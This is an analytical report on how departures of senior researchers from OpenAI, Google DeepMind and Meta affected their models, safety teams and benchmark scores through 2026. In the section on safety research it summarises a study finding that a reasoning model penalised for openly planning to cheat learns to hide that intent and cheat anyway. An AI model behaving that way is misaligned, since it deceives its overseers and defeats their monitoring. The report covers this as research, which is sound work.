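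AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. Its chief executive is Alex LeBrun, once head of engineering at FAIR. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* says that much of the founding team had ties to Meta. The company plans a period of research before it works more widely with customers, and it is interested in uses such as robotics, industrial control and health care.

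LeCun's exit can't explain Llama 4's weaknesses, because the model came out months earlier, and Meta released its much better Muse models after he had gone. Meta may have lost a promising research programme when he left, but only success at AMI Labs would show how promising it was. AMI Labs isn't trying to build a better language model, so it gives OpenAI or Anthropic little reason to hurry for now. LeCun doesn't expect quick results either, saying in June, "It's not going to happen next year."

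## OpenAI after the departures of 2024

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, and the board agreed to reinstate him within days. Over the next year, most of the company's research leaders gradually left. OpenAI still released the first reasoning model and stayed at or near the frontier, though by late 2025 it had fallen behind Google and Anthropic. The departures probably contributed little to that lag, but they more clearly damaged OpenAI's research on long-term safety.

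### The exodus that did not happen

The board fired Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that they were responding to a pattern of behaviour, including resistance to oversight, rather than acting for a single reason, according to Fortune (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal.

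The threat worked partly because the employees had somewhere to go. They wrote in the letter, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Microsoft also ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so the researchers could have resumed work there much sooner than at a new company.

The number of employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft also mattered. A lab that loses ten researchers can promote or hire ten others, but no lab can replace 97% of its staff. The employees would have taken their team-specific knowledge with them intact and left the board with a company that could not train a model. The board could also have met their demand quickly. The researchers who resigned in 2024 had much less leverage because OpenAI could carry on without any one of them.

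People at the centre of the crisis thought the company was close to collapse. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped to remove Altman and then signed the letter. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* quotes his testimony: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives* reports that Murati, the chief technology officer, worried that researchers would go to Google DeepMind and xAI. The remaining directors discussed a merger under Anthropic's leadership, which would have put the people who left in 2020 and 2021 in charge of their old colleagues.

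The employees who signed the letter never had to carry out their threat to leave, so we don't know how many would have gone. Signing was fairly safe once hundreds of colleagues had signed, and many employees were expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, a sale the board's decision had put at risk. The letter is therefore weak evidence that researchers could act together to slow AI down, since a pledge to stop work would cost them money rather than protect it.

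### Who left in 2024, and why

| Function | Who left | Who took over |
|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist | Ilya Sutskever, May | Jakub Pachocki |
| Long-term safety | Jan Leike, May | John Schulman, until August |
| Reinforcement learning and post-training | John Schulman, August; Barret Zoph, September | Liam Fedus for post-training, until March 2025 |
| Head of research | Bob McGrew, September | Mark Chen |
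| Chief technology officer | Mira Murati, September | Several executives |

Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced their exits on the same day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been on leave since August. Fortune (2024) reported in October that several researchers had asked to change teams during a shake-up of the research leadership, and that OpenAI was trying to keep others from joining Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence. But OpenAI could still recruit, and that same week it hired Sébastien Bubeck, Microsoft's vice-president of generative AI research.

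As in 2021, OpenAI filled the top research posts from within, this time with Pachocki and Chen.

The fullest accounts of why people left come from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission and went to trial in spring 2026. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence against Altman, written a 52-page document for the board, and talked with Murati about removing him. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She added that he kept leading the same way after his return.

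At least two of the departures thus followed a struggle over who should run the company. OpenAI was not losing ground at the time, so the concern that people leave labs already in decline applies less here than to Google in 2026. But if Sutskever and Murati had stayed, they would have been working for a chief executive they distrusted, which might also have slowed the research.

Schulman gave a different reason. *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* (Goldman, 2025) quotes his announcement, in which he wrote that he wanted to do hands-on technical work and focus more on alignment. He also denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. Departing executives have good reasons to be polite, but he didn't have to mention the subject. Five months later he left Anthropic too, for Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab.

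Some of the losses were temporary. Zoph and Luke Metz, both co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with their colleague Sam Schoenholz. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who thought money was the main cause, but who also suggested that OpenAI had seen a chance to hurt a competitor's fundraising.

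### What OpenAI released afterwards

| Date | Model | What the leavers had contributed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1, in a preview version | Sutskever was a "foundational contributor"; McGrew and Murati were among the executives in charge |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Planning began about two years earlier, when they were all at OpenAI |
| April 2025 | o3 | The general approach of o1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | The general approach of o1 |
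| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Nothing that anyone has documented |

The most important of these was o1, the first reasoning model. By OpenAI's figures, it averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI released a preview of o1 two weeks before Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced they were leaving, so the model shows what OpenAI could do while they were still there.

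Sutskever's and Schulman's earlier contributions include *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper they wrote with eight colleagues. The team paid people to mark each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong, then trained a second model to predict those marks. Using the second model to choose among many attempted solutions, the team solved 78% of a sample of difficult problems. Sutskever, Schulman, Leike and Yuri Burda left OpenAI in 2024, but Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju and Karl Cobbe stayed and are credited as foundational contributors to o1. OpenAI has never explained exactly how it trained o1, so it is unclear how much the paper contributed to the model.

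The people who left deserve less credit for each successive model. Pachocki and Chen, who helped lead the o1 project, stayed to develop its approach. When GPT-5 came out, Murati had been gone for almost a year and Sutskever for 15 months. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a new state-of-the-art model. GPT-6 Astra followed more than a year later and matched Anthropic's best model on Artificial Analysis's index, though Claude Opus 5.5 passed it within weeks. OpenAI would probably have done worse if it had depended heavily on the leaders who left in 2024.

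### Losses to Meta in 2025

In 2025, OpenAI lost some of the people who had replaced those who left in 2024. In June, Mark Zuckerberg announced the first 11 recruits to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Seven came from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who became the lab's chief scientist. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung followed in July. Five of the 21 people whom OpenAI credits as foundational contributors to o1 went to Meta that summer.

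Meta was far behind on reasoning models and had plenty of chips, so the researchers who left OpenAI for Meta may have helped it more than their absence hurt OpenAI. Meta still took until April 2026 to release a strong model. GPT-5 came out only weeks after they left, so most of the work on it was done while they were still at OpenAI. Any damage would have appeared in OpenAI's models of late 2025 and 2026.

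Meta also recruited from startups founded by former OpenAI staff. Kahn and Goldman report that Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines Lab for Meta, as Daniel Gross had earlier left Safe Superintelligence to do. They suggest that young labs struggle to match established companies on cash pay and computing power, and that shares in an unproven startup are a riskier form of pay.

### Whether OpenAI had lost the ability to pre-train

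The best evidence that the departures hurt OpenAI's models comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI. Its November article *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) says that OpenAI had not successfully pre-trained a new frontier model at full scale and "broadly deployed" it since GPT-4o, released in May 2024. OpenAI announced Sutskever's exit the day after that release. The article calls Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the two best models in the world.

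GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, certainly came from a very large pre-training run, but it doesn't contradict the claim as worded. OpenAI offered it as a preview to paying customers and removed it from its API that July. The article gives no evidence for the claim, which appears in a passage praising Google's chips. Still, OpenAI did go a long time without a widely used model built on a much larger base.

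GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, describes the model as enormous but not very interesting, and calculates that it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token. He took it as a sign that making models bigger was no longer worthwhile. OpenAI had already released smaller reasoning models that were better at mathematics, so customers had little reason to pay for a larger one that did not reason at length.

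Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) say in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Gemini 3 forced Altman to declare his "code red" of December 2025. The code red is good evidence that OpenAI had lost its lead, but Google's better model would have alarmed the company even if no one had left.

Epoch AI's account of gains in post-training explains much of OpenAI's slowness in pre-training better than the departures do. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model that cost only $20 million to pre-train to the same performance.

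OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but every experiment would have taken longer and used more chips. It also needed well-made training problems, which take time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, and that GPT-5 very likely used less training computation in total than GPT-4.5. This comparison relies on estimates because OpenAI doesn't publish how much computation it uses for training.

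Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University describes a similar constraint in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* He says companies had to divide their computing among pre-training, post-training and running models for customers, and didn't have enough of it in one place to do a giant run efficiently. Other labs made much the same choice. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training computation. Resignations at one lab can't be the main cause of a problem that affected nearly every lab.

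This explanation is incomplete if Patel and colleagues are right that Google's pre-training of Gemini 3 was an outstanding success. In that case, a lab could do both kinds of training well by late 2025, and OpenAI's own choices or difficulties must account for part of the gap. Losing experienced people could have been one of those difficulties. Alec Radford, the first author of GPT-2, left in December 2024, and Thinking Machines Lab hired Christian Gibson from OpenAI's supercomputing team.

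Even so, the departures are a poor explanation for a failure in pre-training, because most of them were in other parts of the lab. Schulman and Zoph had led post-training and Leike had led safety research, while Pachocki, who ran GPT-4's pre-training, stayed and became chief scientist. OpenAI did best in post-training, where it had lost the most senior people. Sutskever's judgement about what to train might have made a difference had he stayed, but there is no reason to think he would have insisted on larger runs. In December 2024 he told a conference that pre-training as people knew it would end, because the supply of text was not growing.

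The problem also seems to have been temporary. In August 2026 Kan and colleagues wrote in another SemiAnalysis article that OpenAI had overcome its pre-training issues and was working on a much larger model. The three researchers who had returned that January don't obviously explain the recovery, since they reported to Fidji Simo, who ran products, rather than to Chen.

### What happened to safety research

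In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that share, according to people familiar with its work. They also said, as Quartz relayed, that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

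OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after founding it, after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team was already short of chips before he left, so the weakening of its safety research was partly a cause of the departures as well as an effect.

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April, estimated that nearly half the company's long-term safety staff had left. He told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people had worked on long-term safety and about 16 remained. This is one former employee's count, and it depends on whose work he considered relevant. But Goldman names ten of those who left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, so the estimate is plausible. Kokotajlo said those who left had not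 coordinated but were "individually giving up".

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the team's main paper from December 2023, provides a second measure of the departures. It studied how well people might supervise an AI smarter than they are by having a weak model label the training data for a much stronger one. The strong model often did better than the weak one, though not as well as it did with correct labels. Seven of the paper's 12 authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024, including two whom the company had dismissed.

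Much of this research continued elsewhere. Leike announced that his new team at Anthropic would study weak-to-strong generalisation, among other things. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) called the job almost identical to his old one. The field as a whole may have lost only a few months to disruption. OpenAI lost more, because a researcher at Anthropic can't examine OpenAI's unreleased models or argue against releasing them.

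Some of the team's members stayed at OpenAI and moved to other groups, where they could work on similar projects. Two of them, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, had worked on the weak-to-strong paper. In March 2025 they helped write an influential paper on reading a reasoning model's written thoughts to catch it cheating. They found that if developers penalise a model for thinking openly about cheating, it can learn to hide the intention and cheat anyway. OpenAI still produced valuable safety research, though such papers don't show how much computing power or influence the researchers had.

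A second team, AGI Readiness, studied the risks of AI with broadly human-level abilities and how to reduce them. Team member Rosie Campbell testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team. According to Piedmont Exedra, she could have looked for another job in the company but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She said OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work. In her testimony, she also dated the end of Superalignment to late 2024, but reports at the time put it in May.

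Twelve former employees also criticised OpenAI in a brief filed in Musk's case in April 2025, and one declared that OpenAI had used its charter as a "facade" to manipulate its staff and the public (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI replied that its mission would stay the same and that it was adopting the same legal structure as Anthropic, where some of the signatories worked. Miller (2026) reported in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that several of OpenAI's witnesses denied at the trial that it had abandoned its safety commitments. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

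OpenAI has rebuilt some of its safety organisation. In 2024 it set up a safety committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. It also publishes a safety framework and tests of its models. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness. But TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on its current approach to aligning human-level AI. OpenAI had promised Sutskever and Leike a fifth of its computing power for that research.

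## Google's departures and delayed models in 2026

In February 2026 Google had the top model on a widely used index of AI performance. By early September it ranked seventh among labs on the same index and had lost several of its most senior researchers. The slump began before most of the departures. Google's engineers trace it to decisions made in the summer of 2025, and the slump at least partly caused the departures of 2026. Google has since returned to the top three, but with models it began training before its chief scientist left.

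### The order of events

| Date | Google's models | Google's people |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Google gives coding too low a priority, by its engineers' later account | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 leads many of the main benchmarks | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview comes out | David Silver leaves |
| April 2026 | | Google signs a contract with the Pentagon |
| May 2026 | Google announces Gemini 3.5 Pro for June | London staff try to form a union |
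| June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses its date | Noam Shazeer leaves for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic; Alex Turner resigns over the Pentagon contract |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses another date | |
| 5 August 2026 | Gemini 4 is in training | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le leave; Demis Hassabis gives up daily control of DeepMind |
| September 2026 | News breaks that Google has abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro | |
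| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon comes out | |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon comes out | |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon comes out | |

An engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI on chat, while competitors moved ahead on coding. A DeepMind employee who had worked on training models gave much the same account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*. Both were speaking with hindsight, and Google's results in early 2026 seem at first to contradict them. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the model led Claude Opus 4.6 by four points and ranked first in six of ten categories, including agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming task on its own.

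The weakness showed up on harder tests such as Terminal-Bench 4, where Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about 4% and the best models of September scored around 60%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A Google spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agentic work. So the engineers are probably right about the weakness, whether or not they have dated it correctly.

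Shazeer left in June, too late to explain why Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its first date, since a model Google had promised for that month should have been nearly finished. Three engineers blamed the delays on coding priorities, and The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* cites a Business Insider report that Google had put off one Gemini Pro release because of the model's coding performance. But Shazeer was one of Gemini's technical leaders and left while the team was trying to rescue 3.5 Pro, so his absence could have contributed to the later missed dates and to the decision to abandon the model.

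### Why people left

Nolan spoke to three current DeepMind employees and one former employee, and Axios spoke to half a dozen current and former staff. Some of the reasons they gave for the departures had little to do with Gemini's quality. Well-funded competitors were recruiting aggressively, and shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would have been tempting even if Gemini had been ahead, though probably less so.

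Other reasons came directly from the slump. Catching up for the second time in four years had worn staff out. One engineer who had long been working 60-hour weeks said constant crunch time burns people out. Axios' sources thought low morale was in turn delaying models, which Google denies. If the sources are right, the delays drove people away and made staff unhappy, which caused more delays. Unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters, so these interviews can't show how common the feeling was.

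The military contract, a separate grievance, allows the US Department of Defense to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to reconsider. Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, argued against the deal internally for months and tried to win Dean's support before resigning. According to Axios' sources, the contract comes up often in exit interviews.

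Google signed the contract long after the summer of 2025, so it can't have caused the original neglect of coding. It is also unlikely to explain Shazeer's move to OpenAI, which signed a similar contract. It could have played a part in Jumper's move to Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with Jumper, followed him there. Nolan, however, mentions the three in connection with the staff's worry that power was moving from London to California. Google disputes that it was.

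Google also disputes that the contract has led large numbers of people to leave. It told Axios that attrition among its AI staff was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accept. This may well be true, and Zeki Data's finding that DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures had fallen to about two doesn't contradict it, because the ratio also falls when a lab hires fewer people. But an attrition rate counts the departure of Gemini's co-leader the same as a recent graduate's. Google's figure also covers only the months through the end of June, five weeks before Dean and his colleagues left.

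### The exits of 5 August

Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over running the lab day to day. Axios reported that Google said this change and Dean's departure were unconnected, but The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup* notes that Alphabet did not explain why they happened at the same time.

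The change at the top probably affected Gemini less than the resignations did. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had already been more closely involved than Hassabis in recent model releases. But Dean and Vinyals were Gemini's two remaining technical leaders after Shazeer left, so Google lost all three in about two months.

Alphabet's shares fell 4% to 5% on the news. Investors were reacting to the four researchers' departures, to Hassabis's change of role, and to what both announcements implied about the delayed model, so the fall can't be used to estimate what the researchers were worth to Google.

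### The recovery

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected users on 30 September and to the public about two weeks later. Artificial Analysis gave it 53 on its index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. (The older model had scored 57 in February, but Artificial Analysis had since revised the index, and it now scored 30.)

Artificial Analysis (2026) had placed Google seventh on 4 September, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.AI. Google's rise to the top three 26 days later was too fast to have come from new research. The September ranking reflected what Google had released, and for more than seven months it had released nothing above its smaller, cheaper Flash models. Google's underlying ability had therefore fallen less than the rankings suggested. Part of the slump came from abandoning a model, and a training run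 of this kind can cost as much as $400 million, according to an analyst quoted in Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, a Bloomberg report from September.

The same report describes doubts inside Google about whether Gemini 4 was as good as its scores suggested. People with direct access to the project said it did well on benchmarks but struggled with some coding tasks when employees used it. One said it wasn't especially good at the visual design of apps and websites. Two thought Google had focused too much on raising test scores, a practice the industry calls "benchmaxxing". Google rejected the criticism, and an employee familiar with the model's development said there was a "large consensus" internally that Gemini 4 was at the frontier.

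Some of Argon's results fit the sceptics' account. On a test of office work, it met 65% of the graders' criteria, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded, but it got lower marks for the quality of its analysis and particularly for presentation. On Terminal-Bench 4, though, it scored 57%, close to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The dispute remains open because good scores can't show whether Google had trained too narrowly to get them.

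Google has kept up the pace since then. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon at the top of the index with 59, one point ahead of Opus 5.5. Carbon's score is six points higher than Argon's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis had overhauled the index the day before, more radically than ever, as Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* points out. Carbon's lead lasted at most three weeks. When Google released Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked it third with 61, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. On coding agents, Neon scored 59 against 58 for the best Claude models, so at least on this test, Google had closed the gap that its engineers blamed for the slump.

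### Why the recovery doesn't show that the exits were harmless

Google had begun training Gemini 4 before Dean left. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* described it in August as a "much larger" model already in training, and Hassabis cited progress on it in his memo to staff that day. Dean and Vinyals presumably helped plan it, and Shazeer may have too. Argon came out eight weeks after the August exits and Neon 15 weeks after, too soon for either to have been developed entirely without the people who left.

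Any lasting damage would show up in the next generation of models, which Google will have to design and pre-train without its three former technical leaders. It could take a long time to appear, since Meta's models did well for more than a year after most of LLaMA's authors had left. Even then, Google's growing budget could hide the damage, as Alphabet has told investors that it may spend up to $205 billion on capital investments in 2026.

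The recovery counts against the most pessimistic predictions, such as the commentator Tae Kim's "Game over" when the August exits became public. A lab that depended on these people from day to day would have had trouble finishing its next model. Google still had to complete, test and release Gemini 4 after they left, and it did so faster than it had released anything else that year. Kavukcuoglu may have run the lab better than his predecessors, in which case the good results could hide some harm from the exits.

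### What Discovery Loop is trying to do

Dean and his three co-founders want to automate what they call the experimental loop, in which a researcher proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment, evaluates the result and uses it to decide what to try next. Discovery Loop wants AI systems to run every step, with thousands of loops in parallel. It is starting with machine-learning research and will be its own first customer, so that each improvement in its models and infrastructure helps it find the next. Later it hopes to apply the method to medicine, clean water and other engineering problems.

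According to The Next Web, Le told Wired that the company might discover "a different transformer architecture". Vinyals was more cautious, saying that current models aren't very good at generating new ideas to try. This is a serious limit, because running thousands of experiments at once is much less useful if most of them aren't worth running.

On 2 December Discovery Loop announced a $1.2 billion seed round. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the venture-capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round and that Alphabet took part. By then the company had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents tried to improve its models and infrastructure. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the loops improved anything. According to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe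 científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), Dean claimed that each member of his team was at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knew, but he published no supporting data. The company has not announced a product, a launch date or a valuation.

### Whether a spinout that Alphabet funds is a rival

Discovery Loop hasn't released a general-purpose model, so it is not a frontier rival. It could still become a competitor to Google, and Alphabet's investment would offset only part of the profit Google lost to it. For example, if Alphabet owned 10% of the company (a hypothetical figure, since the real one is undisclosed) and Discovery Loop earned $1 billion in profit that would otherwise have gone to Google, Alphabet's share would be $100 million, leaving it $900 million worse off. Google has also invested in Anthropic, which competes with it for customers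 and has hired many of its researchers.

Google is providing Discovery Loop's computing for the first year, which ties the two companies more closely and gives Google some leverage, since moving a large research operation to another company's chips takes time. The planned joint research might also give Google access to some of what its former employees learn. Axios reported that Dean has nonetheless indicated he left partly for more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries than a public company allows.

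Discovery Loop's effect on the pace of AI depends more on who gets to use its methods than on whether it counts as a rival. If the methods work and Google gets them first, the founders' departure could speed up the lab they left. If Discovery Loop sells them widely, it could speed up every lab without releasing a chatbot. It has started sharing early results with a small group of companies. But Anthropic and OpenAI are already automating their own research and have far more computing power, so Discovery Loop's methods would have to be better than what those labs can develop themselves.

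The company already competes with Google for staff. Thousands of people applied in the first 24 hours, and it has hired about 39 besides the founders, though it hasn't disclosed how many came from Google. Alphabet's investment may therefore be helping the company hire Google's own staff. Refusing to invest probably wouldn't have prevented this, because Dean says investors offered more money than the company wanted to take.

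## Model scores before and after departures

OpenAI's models improved about six times as fast in the 15 months after its research leaders began leaving in May 2024 as in the 14 months before. The departures could still have slowed OpenAI, because other labs' models also improved quickly after May 2024 and the scores are too imprecise to show a delay of a few months.

### What a point on the index means

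Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) because most benchmarks stop being useful within one to three years, once the best models get nearly everything right. GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore have few tests in common that are useful for comparing them. The index compares them indirectly, using other models that were scored on some of the same tests as each.

The method treats a benchmark like an exam of unknown difficulty. It assumes that a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

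expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and s together by finding the values that best fit all the published scores. By mid-2026 it was using more than 50 benchmarks, and it requires at least four results for each model.

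Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes 50% of the time. By that rule, GPT-5's 21-point lead over GPT-4o should correspond to a time horizon about 18 times as long. METR measured 9 minutes for a late-2024 version of GPT-4o and 137 minutes for GPT-5, which is about 15 times as long, so the rule works fairly well here.

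Developers can inflate their models' scores by training them to do well on particular benchmarks. Google DeepMind paid for the research paper behind the index's method, though Epoch AI owns the index and publishes its code.

### OpenAI before and after May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before it announced Ilya Sutskever's exit, so the simplest test compares the company's rate of improvement before and after that model. The scores come from Epoch AI's mid-2026 table.

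| Period | Change in score | Time | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 125.8 to 128.8 | 14 months | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 128.8 to 150.0 | 15 months | 17 |

The first rate depends heavily on which version of GPT-4 is the starting point. OpenAI updated the model in June 2023, and the new version scored only 121.7. Starting there gives a gain of 7.1 points in 11 months, or almost 8 a year, three times the rate in the table. The March version's score is also very uncertain, with an error range of 121.4 to 133.4, so GPT-4o may not have improved on it.

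The second rate includes a lot of work by people who left. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 142.7 in December 2024, so 14 of the 21 points came within seven months of GPT-4o. Sutskever and others who left had contributed to the o1 project. From o1 to GPT-5, OpenAI gained 7.3 points in under eight months, or about 11 a year. This slowdown is no more convincing than the original speed-up as evidence of how the departures affected OpenAI, since o1 was an unusually large jump and some slowing was likely afterwards.

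The whole frontier also sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the best score at each date from late 2021 to the end of 2025. In the best fit, the top score rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. The 90% range for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Because the two lines have to meet, the bend can also fall before the jump in scores that caused it, so the speed-up may not have happened in April.

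Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. OpenAI would have gained from those methods regardless of who left. But its pace can't be usefully compared with the frontier's, because OpenAI made most of the models that set the frontier.

### Comparing OpenAI with other labs

Economists often handle this problem with a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change at the lab that lost people and subtracts the change at labs that didn't:

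effect = (OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (other lab after − other lab before)

Subtracting other labs' score gains from the gains of labs that lost researchers removes anything that raised every lab's score equally, such as better chips. The difference is the effect of the departures only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without them.

In mid-May 2024 the best models from the three leading labs scored within two points of each other. GPT-4o scored 128.8, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 127.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 126.9. The table shows how much each lab's best score had risen by three later dates.

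| Up to | OpenAI's gain | Anthropic's gain | Google's gain | OpenAI minus Anthropic | OpenAI minus Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 19.1 | +4 | +2 |
| 30 November 2025 | 21.7 | 22.8 | 26.3 | −1 | −5 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 32.5 | 34.1 | 28.0 | −2 | +5 |

Compared with Google, the departures appear to have raised OpenAI's score slightly as of August 2025, lowered it by five points as of November and raised it by five points as of the following June. These swings mostly reflect which lab had just released a model. Eleven days after the November date, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which eliminated nearly all of its deficit against Google.

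There is also no reason to think the labs would have improved equally. Anthropic's best score rose by 7.5 points between July 2023 and February 2024, more than twice OpenAI's gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Anthropic and Google were catching up before anyone left OpenAI in 2024.

A more basic problem is that the comparison labs hired people who left. Jan Leike and, for a few months, John Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Google was also affected, since it rehired Noam Shazeer in August 2024. If a departure lowers OpenAI's score by one point and raises Anthropic's by one, the method gives a loss of two points.

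The method also misses any speed-up shared by all labs, which is the effect that matters most for the pace of AI. If a new competitor made every lab move faster by the same amount, the subtraction would remove the whole speed-up. Even with perfect data, the method could show only whether OpenAI lost ground to its rivals.

Chinese labs might make a better comparison, since none of the main groups of leavers went to them. In the scores Epoch AI used for its study of the acceleration, the highest Chinese score rose 19.8 points, from 125.5 in May 2024 (DeepSeek-V2) to 145.3 in July 2025 (a version of Alibaba's Qwen3). OpenAI gained 21.7 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the same set of scores, so this comparison also shows no sign that the departures harmed it.

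But the Chinese labs weren't independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Followers learn from the leaders' releases, so a slowdown at OpenAI could have slowed the Chinese labs too, in which case comparing the two would have hidden the effect.

### Whether departures evened out the race

GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and each leader typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. This may be because researchers moving between labs had spread the ability to build the best models.

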